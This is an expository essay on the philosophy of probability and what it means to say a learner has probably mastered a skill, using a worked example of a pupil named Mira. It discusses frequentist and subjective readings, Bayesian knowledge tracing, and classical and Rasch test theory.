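# Subjective and Objective Probability: Can a Learner's Mastery Be Predicted from Assessment Data?

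## What it means to say a learner has probably mastered a skill

A probability is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how likely something is. Mathematicians agree almost completely on how to calculate with probabilities, but philosophers and statisticians have disagreed since the nineteenth century about what they mean. On the frequency view, a probability is the share of times an outcome occurs in a repeatable series, such as coin tosses. On the degree-of-belief view, it is how confident a particular person is, given what that person knows. The disagreement matters in education because teachers and tutoring programs assign probabilities to individual people. A program may estimate a 95 percent chance that a pupil has mastered a skill and move the pupil on based on that figure.

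Mira's teacher picks ten fraction items at random from a large pool that covers the skill. Each item is one test question, marked right or wrong, and Mira answers eight correctly. What can the teacher conclude?

Specialists in criterion-referenced measurement, which compares a learner with a fixed standard and not with other learners, generally define mastery in terms of the whole pool of items. *Test Length and Accuracy of Pass/Fail Decisions in CRM* (de Gruijter, 1985) gives the usual definition, that a master is someone who can answer at least a set proportion of the pool. Here the standard is 80 percent, and p is the true proportion of the pool that Mira would get right. Nobody observes p, because nobody gives a child every item in the pool.

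Mira's score falls exactly on the standard, but her p could lie on either side of it. De Gruijter tabulates the error rates for a ten-item test with a pass mark of eight. A learner who can answer 65 percent of the pool passes 26 times in 100, and one who can answer 85 percent fails 18 times in 100. Reducing both error rates to 17 percent takes 19 items. So a pass on ten items is decent evidence of mastery but far from proof, even if the items are a random draw from the pool.

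### Three questions about Mira

"Has Mira got it?" can mean at least three things: whether she will get the next item right, whether she has mastered the skill now, or how soon she will master it. People often use one percentage to answer all three questions, though they have different answers and have to be checked in different ways.

A prediction about Mira's next item is easy to check, because the teacher can set the item and see her answer. Present mastery is harder to check. Under the pool definition, the teacher could in principle check it by setting the entire pool, if Mira neither tired nor learned anything along the way. Much learning software instead treats mastery as a latent state, a condition such as "knows the skill" that the software infers from answers and never observes. Predicting when Mira will master the skill also requires an assumption about how fast she learns from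 practice.

The gap between the first two questions has an exact form in Bayesian knowledge tracing, a model that revises the probability that a learner is in a "known" state after each answer. A learner who knows the skill may slip, and one who does not may guess. Meng, Zhang and Lin (2026), in *One Mastery Threshold Does Not Fit All Knowledge Tracing Models*, write the link as

P(correct) = P(know) × (1 − slip) + (1 − P(know)) × guess.

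Suppose the slip rate is 10 percent, the guess rate is 20 percent, and the probability that Mira knows the skill is 95 percent. Her chance of getting the next item right is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.2, or 86.5 percent. Even if she certainly knew the skill, it would be 90 percent. Under the pool definition, too, a learner whose p is exactly 0.8 is certainly a master but will still miss about one item in five.

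The difference between the chance that a pupil has mastered a skill and the chance that the pupil's next answer is correct matters because other widely used programs, built on neural networks, estimate only the chance of a correct answer. Engineers can adjust those estimates to match how often pupils actually answer correctly, but Meng and colleagues point out that this does not turn them into probabilities of mastery. Software for fitting the older kind of model, such as *StanBKT* (2026), computes the two probabilities separately.

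Sometimes a right answer is evidence of weaker understanding. Robert Mislevy, a psychometrician at the Educational Testing Service, gives an example in *Evidence and Inference in Educational Assessment* (1996), in which children predict which way a balance beam will tip. The youngest reasoners look only at the weights, and on problems where the heavier side goes down they are right about 97 percent of the time. Children two stages further on understand more but do worse on these problems. They know that distance from the pivot matters too but cannot yet combine it with weight, so the model treats them as guessing, with one chance in three of being right.

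Mislevy also looks at fraction subtraction, using answers from 530 middle-school pupils. Some items require borrowing from a whole number, others require simplifying the result, and many require several such steps. A pupil who misses mostly the items that need simplifying almost certainly lacks that one step and has probably mastered the rest. Mira's eight out of ten could come from a missing step like this or from two careless slips, and the teacher should respond differently in each case.

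The choice of what a mastery test should estimate comes before any calculation. Wilcox (1980), in *Determining the length of a criterion-referenced test*, calls this a fundamental problem and lists three candidates: the chance of answering a typical item correctly, the chance of having acquired a typical skill from some collection of skills, and a score on an underlying trait.

How soon a pupil is judged to have probably mastered a skill can depend heavily on the model. Meng and colleagues ran several models over the same records of American middle-school mathematics practice and counted how many attempts pupils needed before each model's output reached 0.80. The average was 1.4 attempts for Bayesian knowledge tracing and 2.4 for one of the neural models. Both averages exclude pupils for whom the model's output never reached 0.80.

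### The rules that all parties accept

The rules for calculating probabilities do not settle what probability means, because the rival schools share them. Andrey Kolmogorov, a Russian mathematician, published the standard version in 1933. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) sets out his three axioms. The first is that no probability is less than zero. The second is that the probability that some possible outcome happens is 1. The third is that if two things cannot both happen, the probability that one or the other does is the sum of their separate probabilities. It follows that if the probability that Mira has mastered fractions is 0.95, the probability that she has not is 0.05.

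In *On Individual Risk* (2018), a survey of what a probability about one person could mean, Philip Dawid writes that the axioms are "largely accepted by all the main factions." The physics text *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics* (2026) likewise describes them as common to objectivists, subjectivists and formalists (who treat probability as pure notation). The one remaining dispute is whether the addition rule extends to infinitely many alternatives, which doesn't affect Mira's case.

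Conditional probability is the probability of one thing given another. To find the probability of A given B, divide the probability that both happen by the probability of B:

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B).

A fair die lands on 1 with probability 1/6 and on an odd number with probability 1/2, so the probability of a 1 given an odd number is 1/3.

Bayes' theorem takes one more step. The probability that A and B both happen equals P(A | B) × P(B), and it also equals P(B | A) × P(A). Set the two equal, divide, and for a hypothesis H and evidence E the result is

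P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

Bayes' theorem uses the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis, which is often easy to work out, to calculate the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence, which is usually what one wants to know.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistics* (2014) has a neat example. A student claims to taste whether the milk or the tea went into the cup first. Either she is guessing, and is right half the time, or she has some ability, and is right three times in four. Before the test, one gives the ability a probability of 1/3. She then gets five cups out of five. Someone with the ability does that with probability (3/4)^5, which is 243/1024, and a guesser with probability (1/2)^5, which is 32/1024. Bayes' theorem gives

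(1/3 × 243) / (1/3 × 243 + 2/3 × 32) = 243/307,

or about 79 percent.

The same calculation is easier to follow with counts of students. If 1,024 of 3,072 students have the ability and the other 2,048 are guessing, then on average 243 of the able students and 64 of the guessers will get all five cups right. That makes 307 perfect scores, 243 of them from able students. Nobody in any school of probability objects to this calculation. The objection begins when there is only one student, she was not drawn from any group, and the starting figure of 1/3 is just somebody's opinion. The arithmetic is the same, but people disagree about whether 1/3 was ever a probability.

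### Two readings of the word

On the objective reading, a probability is a feature of the world that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. The most common version is the frequency view. In *A unified interpretation of probability*, Louis Vervoort (2026) defends a modern form of it that allows numerical probabilities only for events that happen, or could happen, repeatedly in similar conditions, with frequencies that settle down as the trials accumulate. He argues that scientists always measure a probability by counting. Richard von Mises, his main inspiration, said that the probability of a single person's death has no meaning. For everyday talk about whether a particular person will do something, Vervoort recommends the word "likelihood" instead. A second objective version treats a probability as a propensity, the strength of a physical set-up's or a person's tendency to produce an outcome.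 A propensity can belong to a single case, though Dawid finds little guidance on how to measure one except by going back to frequencies.

On the subjective reading, a probability is a particular person's degree of confidence, given the information that person has. It can apply to anything the person is unsure about, such as tomorrow's rain, the author of an anonymous letter, or whether Mira has mastered fractions. Two people can hold different probabilities for the same thing without either being mistaken. Mira's teacher, who has watched her work all year, may say 90 percent, while a substitute who has seen only the ten answers says 60. But a person's degrees of belief must obey the axioms of probability, or the person will accept bets that are certain to lose money overall. They must also change in a regular way as evidence comes in. Within those limits, the stricter subjectivists let people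 start with any probabilities they like.

Some philosophers take a position in between, holding that evidence supports a claim to a definite degree regardless of what anyone thinks. On this view, a score of eight out of ten, together with the relevant background, would fix a single correct probability that Mira has mastered the skill. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore separates two distinctions: whether a probability describes the world or someone's knowledge of it, and whether it depends on who is judging. A probability of this middle kind concerns knowledge but is still objective, because it doesn't depend on who is judging.

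### Interpretation and statistical method

The two readings correspond roughly to the two main schools of statistics. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) attributes the difference between the schools to how each interprets probability. But choosing a statistical method is separate from choosing what probability means.

Frequentist statistics treats the unknown quantity as fixed and judges a procedure by how often it would err over repeated use. The error rates above for a pass mark of eight are frequentist. They describe how often the test would misclassify learners at 65 and 85 percent, but they don't give the probability that Mira, having passed, is a master. Bayesian statistics gives that probability by starting with a probability distribution for p before the data, called the prior, and using Bayes' theorem to turn it into a distribution after the data, called the posterior.

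If probabilities are frequencies and Mira has a single fixed p, there are no repeated cases in which to count how often p is at least 0.8, so the Bayesian calculation cannot begin. Someone who takes probabilities to be degrees of belief can still assign a probability to the claim that p is at least 0.8, which is why Bayesian methods are naturally paired with the subjective reading.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy nevertheless calls the match "far from exact". A frequentist test that wrongly rejects a true hypothesis at most 5 percent of the time is usually explained by imagining endless repetitions, but Dawid thinks the 5 percent could just as well be a chance that concerns this one use of the test. Conversely, a Bayesian calculation can use frequencies. In the balance-beam study, Mislevy takes as his prior the estimated proportions of children at each stage in an earlier sample.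 One correct answer to a problem where only the distances differ raises the probability that a child is at the third of the four rule-using stages from 27.5 to 46.6 percent, and lowers the probability of the first from 22.7 to 1 percent. A frequentist about probability can accept these numbers as statements about children like this one, but the choice of formula doesn't settle what they mean for this child.

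Suppose the screen on Mira's desk shows a 95 percent probability that she has mastered a skill. On the pool definition, mastery is a yes-or-no fact, since her p either reaches 0.8 or does not, so the 95 percent must describe something else. It may report another fact about Mira or the state of someone's information about her. Mislevy criticises the early literature on testing for blurring this line between what a student knows and what an observer knows about the student. An objectivist has to locate the 95 percent in the world, perhaps in the share of masters among pupils with records like Mira's, or in some tendency of her own. A subjectivist takes it to describe the information that the teacher, or whoever built the program, has about her, and expects it to change when they see her homework, although Mira herself has not changed. The statistician David Spiegelhalter is close to the subjectivist.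 In an essay excerpted in *Why probability probably doesn't exist* (2025), he describes any numerical probability as constructed from judgements and often doubtful assumptions.

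## Probability as long-run frequency

The frequency view starts from a fact familiar to insurers and gamblers, that single cases are hard to predict but large numbers of them are not. John Venn, a nineteenth-century English logician, built a theory of probability on this fact. His basic object was the series, a long run of cases that look disorderly individually but orderly together. For example, he read the statement that two in three newborn children will die before the age of 63 as a claim that the proportion settles near two-thirds as one examines more children. The statement does not imply that exactly twenty of the next thirty children will die before that age.

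As a coin is tossed more times, the proportion of heads settles near one half, even though the difference between the numbers of heads and tails tends to grow. That difference is six or more in about one in nine runs of ten tosses, and in about seven in eight runs of a thousand. The proportion of heads is still usually much closer to one half in the longer runs.

Venn went further and identified the probability with the proportion. He wrote of male and female births that "probability is nothing but that proportion". The philosopher Alan Hájek, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on interpretations of probability, calls this finite frequentism. On this definition, the probability of an attribute in a finite group is the share of the group that actually has it. If 200 pupils have scored eight out of ten on the test Mira took, and 130 of them are masters, the probability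 of mastery in that group is 0.65.

Proportions in small groups are crude, and a different group of 200 would give a somewhat different number. Partly for these reasons, Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher of science, and Richard von Mises, an Austrian-born mathematician, turned to infinite series. Nobody has an infinite series of tosses or pupils, so this version, hypothetical frequentism, defines a probability as the value that the relative frequency would approach if the series went on for ever. Reichenbach excluded infinite series in which the relative frequency never settles on a value.

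### Von Mises's collective

Von Mises gave the most exact version in *Probability, Statistics and Truth*, first published in German in 1928. He allowed probabilities only in what he called a collective, an endless series of results that meets two conditions.

One condition is that the relative frequency of each result has a limit. If A occurs n(A) times in the first n trials, then

P(A) = lim n(A)/n as n grows without end.

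For any margin, however small, there is a point in the series after which the proportion always stays within that margin of P(A).

The other condition is randomness. In the series heads, tails, repeated forever, the limiting frequency of heads is one half, but anyone who bets on heads at every odd-numbered toss wins every time. Von Mises ruled out such series by requiring that the limit stay the same in any part of the series picked out by a rule. The rule may use the position of a trial and the results before it, but not the result of the trial itself, a proviso that Broad (1937) also stresses in his review of the theory.

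A fraction test could easily fail this condition. Suppose every fifth item on an endless worksheet requires simplifying, and a pupil gets those items wrong and all the others right. Her frequency of correct answers settles at 0.8, but it is 0 if we select only every fifth item. Drawing the items at random, as Mira's teacher did, removes the pattern.

Mathematicians found it hard to say which selection rules should count. Steeger (2022), in *Hypothetical frequencies as approximations*, recounts Jean Ville's 1939 proof that for any countable list of permitted rules, some series passes them all, but its share of heads eventually approaches one half only from above. A gambler who always bet on heads in such a series would end up ahead. Steeger therefore drops the randomness condition from the definition and keeps the limit. Vervoort also thinks the condition unnecessary.

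The rules of probability follow from the limit. If A and B cannot both happen, the number of trials with A or B is the number with A plus the number with B. Dividing by the number of trials, n, and letting n grow gives the addition rule. A frequentist can therefore explain why probabilities obey the axioms, which the other schools have to defend in some other way.

### Why von Mises denied Mr. X a probability of death

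Von Mises's best-known example is Mr. X, a forty-year-old man with life insurance. The insurer knows how often such men die within the year, but von Mises held that it makes no sense to speak of Mr. X's own probability of dying, even if we know his health in detail.

Because this view defines a probability as a frequency in a collective, the insurer's figure describes the whole group of insured men and, as Yap puts it in an article on teaching probability, not any particular man in it. Mr. X also belongs to other groups, such as male smokers over forty, whose death rates differ. One could try to find his own rate by adding characteristics to narrow the group, but there is no natural place to stop until he is the only member left, and then there is no series in which to measure a frequency.

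The same steps apply to "Mira has probably mastered fractions." The definition requires a series of cases in which mastery recurs, and the obvious one consists of pupils who scored eight out of ten on a test like hers. The frequency is already harder to find for Mira than for Mr. X, because insurers can count deaths from death certificates, but a teacher would have to give every pupil the whole pool of items to count those who have mastered fractions.

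Suppose somebody did this and found that 65 percent were masters. That figure describes the whole group. It would have been almost the same if Mira had missed the test, and we can't infer from it whether she is one of the 65 percent. She also belongs to the group of pupils whose only mistakes were in simplifying, and to the group of pupils at her school, and the share of masters may be different in each. If we narrow the group further by her homework, age and teacher, it soon contains only Mira, and the share of masters in it is either 0 or 100 percent.

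The conclusion depends on the definition and on a frequency belonging to a group. The remarks about other groups and narrower groups only rule out one way of avoiding it. So a defender of Mira's 95 percent has to reject the definition, because finding the perfect group would not help.

Hájek thinks von Mises gave up more than he acknowledged. A collective is infinite, so by the same reasoning "probability of death" has no meaning for a million people either, or for any finite number. Von Mises granted that death statistics do not form a collective directly, and looked for ways to reduce them to collectives. He said the same of successive observations of a physical system that changes over time, and it seems to apply to the answers of a pupil who learns while answering.

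### Three of Hájek's thirty arguments

Hájek published fifteen arguments against finite frequentism in 1997 and fifteen against hypothetical frequentism in 2009. Many concern atoms, infinite sets or technical details of the probability axioms, but three apply directly to a person who is tested once.

The most famous problem for finite frequentism is the single case. If someone tosses a coin once and then destroys it, the frequency of heads is 0 or 1, even if the coin was fair. With n tosses, the frequency can only be a multiple of 1/n, so an odd number of tosses can never give one half. For Mira's ten answers, the probability can only be a multiple of 10 percent. Whether Mira is a master is a single case, so its probability must be 0 or 1 and cannot be 95 percent.

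Von Mises would have agreed, and added that this is why nobody should ask for the probability of a single case. Steeger instead treats a probability as an approximate description of finite frequencies, and says that for the destroyed coin we can reasonably consider how a large but finite number of tosses would have gone. This works for Mira's next answer, because if we set her another 500 items at her present level of skill, the share she got right could be 0.8 or 0.73. But it doesn't work for mastery. If we checked 500 times whether her true proportion is at least 0.8, the result would be the same every time, so the frequency would still be 0 or 1.

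The phrase "at her present level of skill" is also disputed. Hájek describes a darts player whose throws affect her confidence and whose aim improves with practice, so that no two throws are alike. Steeger answers by imagining a series of throws in which the player's skill stays fixed. Hájek objects that a fixed skill is really a propensity, a tendency in the player, and that the frequencies then add nothing to the account. Steeger replies that they still explain why the numbers satisfy the rules of probability.

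Hájek's second relevant argument is that no fact settles what an endless series would have shown. Such a series would need a coin that never wears out, or a pupil who answers fraction items forever without getting bored or growing up. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey compared asking how an unmade toss would have landed to asking the mass of a tenth planet. Hájek thinks the toss is the worse case, because if there were already a fact about how it would land, it would not be a matter of chance. Actual results don't settle the matter either, because any ten answers can begin an endless series with any limiting frequency.

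Vervoort answers that physicists often rely on this sort of "would". Textbooks define the electric field at a point by the force that would act on a small charge placed there, and few people find that mysterious. Steeger gives a more precise answer. The ratio of a sphere's surface to its volume is 3/r, where r is the radius, and it approaches 0 as r grows. Zero therefore describes the ratio well in very large spheres, although no infinite sphere exists. In the same way, a limiting frequency can describe a long finite run without anyone believing in an endless one.

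This reply seems fair for coins, where long runs exist, but it helps less with Mira's ten answers. If her true proportion is 0.8 and her answers are independent, the share she gets right in n answers typically differs from 0.8 by about √(0.8 × 0.2 / n). The typical error is about 13 percentage points for ten answers and 2 for 400.

The third argument is that a limiting frequency depends on the order in which results are counted. In the usual order, half of the whole numbers are even. If they are listed as 1, 3, 5, 2, 7, 9, 11, 4 and so on, with an even number in every fourth place, the frequency of even numbers tends to one quarter. Reordering an endless series of coin tosses can likewise give the frequency of heads any limit. Hájek imagines a coin tossed repeatedly on a train moving back and forth. In order of time, the results repeat heads, heads, tails, so two-thirds are heads. In order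 of position along the track, heads and tails alternate, so half are heads. He sees no reason to prefer either order.

Vervoort argues that experiments do have a natural order, because their trials follow one another in time or the experimenter draws them at random from the series. A pattern that someone reads off a map, he says, is not an experiment. He adds that perfectly regular tosses are not random. Steeger points out that order makes no difference in a finite group. This solves the problem for the item pool, since Mira's true proportion is the same in whatever order the items come. Pupils have no natural order, and an endless series of them could run by age, by surname or by date of test. But a frequentist who is content with large finite groups of pupils can ignore this as well.

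All these replies rest on a more general one, that the theory is only about mass phenomena. Von Mises wanted an account of dice, births, insurance and gases. Steeger likewise sets out to explain the probabilities in scientific theories, and leaves aside the weight of evidence in a courtroom or somebody's confidence that it will rain. This restriction makes the position consistent, but critics complain that it ignores the single case instead of solving it. Their complaint is fair when a teacher has to decide today whether one pupil moves on. The frequentist can tell her how often a rule for moving pupils on will go wrong, but cannot give her the probability that Mira has mastered the material.

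### A frequency theory from 2026

Vervoort's unified interpretation, the most recent attempt to defend von Mises's theory, does not require infinitely many trials. He defines a probability only up to a precision, δ. An outcome has a probability if experimenters can repeat the trial n times in identical conditions, with n large enough for the chosen δ, and if the outcome's relative frequency then stays within δ of a constant as n grows. The probability is that relative frequency, the number of times the outcome occurs divided by n.

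A long-run frequency depends mainly on the conditions of the trial. Vervoort divides these into the object under test, whatever starts the trial, and whatever records the result. For a die, they are the die, the hand and the table. For a fraction item, they might be the pupil, the way the teacher picks and sets the item, and the marking.

The definition improves on the old one by giving probabilities to large finite groups, so the share of masters among several thousand pupils can count as a probability with a stated precision. Vervoort also uses it to explain why probability looks subjective. Bob, who knows only that one bus comes every hour, gives himself 5 chances in 60 of catching one in the next five minutes. Alice, who can see the whole city from a tower, puts the chance near 1. Vervoort says they don't disagree, because they observe under different conditions and so measure the probabilities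 of different events. On this account, the teacher who gives Mira 90 percent and the substitute who gives her 60 would be talking about different series, one of pupils with a year's work like hers and the other of pupils with ten answers like hers.

He extends this to Bayesian calculations with an example from the physicist Edwin Jaynes. Ten machines each turn out one defective part in six, and an eleventh turns out one in three. Each machine fills its own box. Someone picks a box at random, takes out a part, and finds it defective. The probability that the box came from the bad machine is

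(1/11 × 1/3) / (1/11 × 1/3 + 10/11 × 1/6) = 1/6.

Jaynes treated the probability that a defective part came from the bad machine as the probability of a hypothesis. Vervoort points out that a robot could repeat the whole procedure, and that one in six of the trials with a defective part would involve the bad machine. Mastery can be treated the same way, with pupils in place of boxes and answers in place of parts, provided that someone picks pupils at random from a population whose share of masters is known. This condition fits von Mises's maxim, "Probability in, probability out". Vervoort conjectures that every coherent subjective theory can be translated into frequencies in this way, but says he has not checked them all.

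The drawback is greatest for individual people. Vervoort says that his definition "dissolves" the problem of the single case, but it does so by denying numerical probabilities to events that nobody can repeat, such as a particular dictator starting a world war. Von Mises gave the same answer, and a reader who found it evasive in 1928 has no new reason to accept it. In place of a probability, Vervoort offers a "likelihood", which is roughly what the teacher wanted a number for.

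Frequencies in groups of people may not settle either. Vervoort discusses the number of patients in a hospital department, where a new vaccine may shift the frequencies during the count. When frequencies do not settle, he calls the ratios "quasi-probabilities" and warns that probability theory does not reliably apply to them. A new textbook or teacher could also shift the share of masters among pupils who score eight out of ten.

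The word "identical" also poses a difficulty. No two trials are alike in every respect, so Vervoort counts conditions as identical insofar as a stable distribution of results emerges from them. That may be good enough in a laboratory, where a physicist can spend months adjusting the apparatus until the frequencies settle. But it means nobody can tell in advance which pupils are similar enough to Mira to belong in her series. Someone first has to collect a long record of pupils and see whether the share who have achieved mastery holds steady.

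## What can be repeated when one learner is tested

Mira took one test of ten items on one day. To get a probability from that test, a frequentist must identify something about it that could be repeated. This could be the teacher's draw of items, Mira's answer to an item, or the testing of another pupil like her. Psychometricians, who work on the statistical theory of mental tests, have tried all three.

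### New items for the same pupil

The draw is the easiest to repeat. Keep Mira as she is, with true proportion p, and let the teacher draw another ten items from the pool, and then another ten. Psychometricians call this domain sampling. If the pool is large, Mira gets each newly drawn item right with probability p, and one draw does not affect the next. There are 45 ways to get exactly eight items right out of ten, ten ways to get nine, and one way to get all ten. So if the pass mark is eight,

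P(pass) = 45p⁸(1 − p)² + 10p⁹(1 − p) + p¹⁰.

For a pupil exactly at the standard, with p = 0.8, the three terms are about 30, 27 and 11 percent, so she passes about 68 percent of the time. A pupil at 0.6, well short of mastery, passes about 17 percent of the time, and one at 0.9 passes about 93 percent of the time.

Von Mises could have accepted these figures, because a computer can keep drawing items indefinitely. But the figures, like de Gruijter's error rates, are calculated from a known p, and Mira's teacher has only the score.

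If a pupil gets eight questions out of ten right, the exact 95 percent confidence interval for the share of the question pool the pupil would get right runs from about 0.44 to 0.97, by a method that C. J. Clopper and Egon Pearson published in 1934. A pupil at the lower end would score eight or more only 2.5 percent of the time, and a pupil at the upper end would score eight or fewer only 2.5 percent of the time. The interval therefore includes pupils who would get less than half the pool right as well as pupils who would get nearly all of it right.

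The 95 percent describes how the method performs over repeated tests. If the teacher kept drawing new tests for one pupil and calculated an interval from each score, at least 95 percent of the intervals would contain that pupil's p, whatever its value. For a pupil whose p is 0.8, the figure is 99.4 percent, because only a score of four or less gives an interval that misses 0.8.

The probability that Mira's p lies between 0.44 and 0.97 need not be 95 percent. Suppose a school has 10,000 pupils who all have a p of 0.3. About 14 of them will score exactly eight by luck, and the interval from 0.44 to 0.97 will be wrong for all 14, even though the method gives nearly 99 percent of the school's pupils an interval that contains 0.3. In another school, where every pupil has a p of 0.8, the same interval is right for everybody who scores eight. How often it is right for pupils with Mira's score therefore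 depends on who sits the test, which the calculation leaves out and a Bayesian would include as a prior.

These frequencies may also have nothing to do with Mira. Van der Linden (1979), in *Binomial Test Models and Item Difficulty*, contrasts two views of how a person answers an item. On the deterministic view, Mira would always get some items right and always get the others wrong. Testing her is then like drawing marbles from a vase of red and white ones, where the colours are fixed and only the draw is random. If the teacher gave her the same ten items again, and Mira had forgotten them, she would score eight again. On this view, the 68 percent describes the random selection of items, and there would be no such figure if the teacher had picked the ten by hand.

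Van der Linden thinks the marble picture is wrong for people, who get tired, misread questions, guess, and make slips of the pen. He prefers the stochastic idea, in which Mira has some probability of getting each item right, and the probability may differ from item to item. Her true proportion is the average of these probabilities over the pool, so even testing her on every item would not measure it exactly. If the pool has 200 items and Mira has an 80 percent chance on each, she is a master by definition, but she would get fewer than 160 right a little under half the time.

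He also concludes that the binomial formula above then holds only if all the items are equally hard for the pupil. This restriction matters when the test is one fixed set of ten items. Suppose Mira always answers half the items in the pool correctly and has a 60 percent chance on each of the others. Her average is 0.8, but on a test made up entirely of the harder items she passes only 17 percent of the time. If the teacher instead draws new items at random for each test, each answer is right with probability 0.8 overall, and the pass rate is again 68 percent.

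### The same item for the same pupil

If Mira's answer to a single item can vary, her chance of getting it right also looks like a frequency, the share of right answers she would give if somebody set her that item over and over. Classical test theory, the main theory of test scores until the 1960s, depends on this idea. In the version that Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick published in 1968, a person's true score is the average over endless repetitions of the same test, and the error is the difference between an actual score and that average.

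The idea came from astronomy, where repeated measurements of a distant planet's position differ slightly. If many small, unrelated disturbances cause the differences, they tend to cancel out, and the average settles near the true position. The method depends on earlier readings not changing the planet, whereas people change when they answer questions. The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch reported in *An Individualistic Approach to Item Analysis* (1966) that results on his intelligence tests usually improved when people took them a second time. Many repetitions seemed hopeless to him because people would soon recognise the questions.

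Lord and Novick avoided this problem with a thought experiment from the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld. Somebody asks a Mr Brown whether he is in favour of the United Nations, wipes his memory of the question, and asks him again, many times. Mr Brown isn't certain how he feels, so his answers vary. The proportion of favourable answers is his probability of giving one. In the same way, one could set Mira a fraction item, wipe her memory of it, and set it again. If she got it right 80 times in 100, her probability of answering it correctly would be about 0.8.

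Lord and Novick called the distribution of scores over such a series a propensity distribution. Denny Borsboom suggests in his dissertation, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, that they took the word from the philosopher Karl Popper, who offered propensities as an objective alternative to von Mises's frequencies. Popper held that a probability is a physical property of a thing together with its set-up, so even a coin destroyed after one toss can have had a propensity of one half to land heads. This view therefore appeals to anyone who wants a probability for one person on one occasion.

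Propensities, however, are less closely connected to anything observable than frequencies are, and Borsboom cites a jibe that they operate under a "conservation of mystery". A coin with a propensity of one half could logically land tails every time, forever. Frequencies obey the axioms of probability because they come from counting. Propensities are supposed to obey them too, but it is less clear why a physical tendency must.

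If Lord and Novick already had propensities, it is odd that they also wanted the Mr Brown thought experiment. Borsboom guesses that propensities alone would have let them attach probabilities to a single answer, but would not have justified calling the average the true score and the rest random error. For that they needed something like the astronomer's long series of observations. A real series of answers from one person would be neither steady nor random, so they imagined a series that was both. Borsboom also considers why they did not treat the true score as a researcher's expectation, with probability understood as degree of belief. A researcher who knew nothing about two pupils would then have to say, before the test, that both had the same true score, which is not what testers mean by the term.

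It is hard to see how a series that cannot happen could give a number its meaning. Borsboom replies that statisticians rely on such series all the time. Like the other standard tools of frequentist statistics, a confidence interval refers to repetitions that nobody carries out. He argues that if the brainwashing thought experiment is ridiculous, the imagined random sampling from ideal populations in most psychological research is open to the same objection.

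This is a fair point against anyone who accepts one case and ridicules the other, but the two are not equally bad. Nobody doubts what a long series of item draws would look like, and a computer can produce one. A real series of Mr Brown's answers would go wrong in a predictable way, because he would remember what he said last time. Steeger defends limiting frequencies as approximations to long finite runs, but this doesn't help here, because the theory has to exclude the long runs that people could actually produce.

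The story also doesn't specify what stays the same in each repetition. Sijtsma and Junker (2006), in *Item Response Theory*, list things that may change a person's score when they retake the same test, such as a bad night's sleep, a cold, or noise in the room. Suppose Mira slept badly before the test. Her frequency of right answers on an item may be 0.7 if every repetition starts from that morning, and 0.8 if the repetitions range over ordinary mornings. If the repetitions keep everything the same, down to the state of her brain, she might give the same answer each time, and the frequency would be 0 or 1. Borsboom mentions other versions of the story, in which someone tests many exact copies of the person or gives the person an endless supply of equivalent tests. There is no obvious reason why all these versions should give the same number.

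Popper's view avoids some of this, because a propensity does not get its meaning from repetitions. But a propensity still belongs to a particular set-up, so somebody has to decide whether the bad night is part of it. A teacher can measure Mira's propensity on an item only through her answers to other items or other pupils' answers to this one. Even if the teacher knew that propensity, it would be the chance of a right answer, not of mastery.

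### Other pupils of the same ability

Item response theory, which supplies the models behind many modern tests, relates each individual answer to the person's ability and the item's difficulty. Rasch's model is the simplest of these models. Rasch disliked describing a pupil by comparing them with some population, and wanted a model in which the population could be ignored.

His formula gives each person an ability, ξ, and each item an easiness, ε. Their product is the odds on a right answer, so

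P(correct) = ξε / (1 + ξε).

Easiness is measured relative to a standard item, whose easiness is set to 1. If Mira's ability is 4, her odds of getting the standard item right are 4 to 1, a probability of 0.8. Her odds are 2 to 1 on an item half as easy, a probability of about 0.67, and 8 to 1 on an item twice as easy, or about 0.89.

Rasch made three assumptions: that a person has some probability of success on each attempt at an item, that the odds of success are the product of a factor for the person and a factor for the item, and that a person's answers are independent of one another given those factors. He admitted that the second assumption might seem bold, even artificial. He needed it because nobody could measure one person's probability of success on one item by repeating the item, the way experimenters ask someone many times whether a faint stimulus is present.

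The model makes a prediction that can be checked by counting. Suppose pupils answer the standard item and one a quarter as easy. A pupil of ability 4 has chances of 0.8 and 0.5 of getting them right, so she gets only the standard one right with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and only the harder one with probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. A pupil of ability 1 has chances of 0.5 and 0.2, which again give 0.4 and 0.1. The model therefore predicts that, at every ability, four-fifths of the pupils who get exactly one item right get the standard one. For items of easiness ε₁ and ε₂, the share who get the first right is ε₁/(ε₁ + ε₂), which does not depend on ability. Rasch could therefore check whether the share was the same in groups split by schooling or social class.

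We can compare two people with the same algebra. If Mira's ability is 4 and her classmate Ben's is 1, Mira should be right on four-fifths of the items that only one of them gets right, however hard the items are. But Rasch notes that this does not work in practice, because each person answers too few items, while plenty of people answer each item. So the easiness of the items is estimated from many people's answers, even though the model is meant to leave the population out.

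The model also implies that once the teacher knows Mira's total score, knowing which items she got right doesn't change the estimate of her ability. That fits badly with the pupils in Mislevy's fraction study who had mastered everything except simplifying. Rasch would have used the pattern of answers to check whether the model applied, not to estimate ability.

The formula does not specify the source of the chance. Rasch wrote that he had taken no side on whether test answers can be completely explained by their causes. Allan Birnbaum's chapter *Some Latent Trait Models* (1968), in Lord and Novick's book, defines the probability of a right answer as the probability that "a randomly selected examinee of given ability" answers correctly. He allows this probability to be taken over people alone or over people and repetitions together.

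Paul Holland (1990), in *On the Sampling Theory Foundations of Item Response Theory Models*, presented a choice between a "stochastic subject", where the chance is in the person, as with Mr Brown, and random sampling, where it comes from picking the person. Holland favoured sampling. He is reported to have said that the stochastic subject, like God, is not needed, and he called his own paper "decidedly one-sided".

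Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003), in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, illustrate this contrast with John, a man of well below average intelligence who has a probability of 0.70 of completing "2 + 2 = …" correctly. If John is a stochastic subject, 0.70 is his own probability of answering correctly. On the sampling reading, 70 percent of the people at John's level are certain to get the item right and 30 percent are certain to get it wrong. John belongs to one of these groups, and 0.70 is the probability of picking someone from the first.

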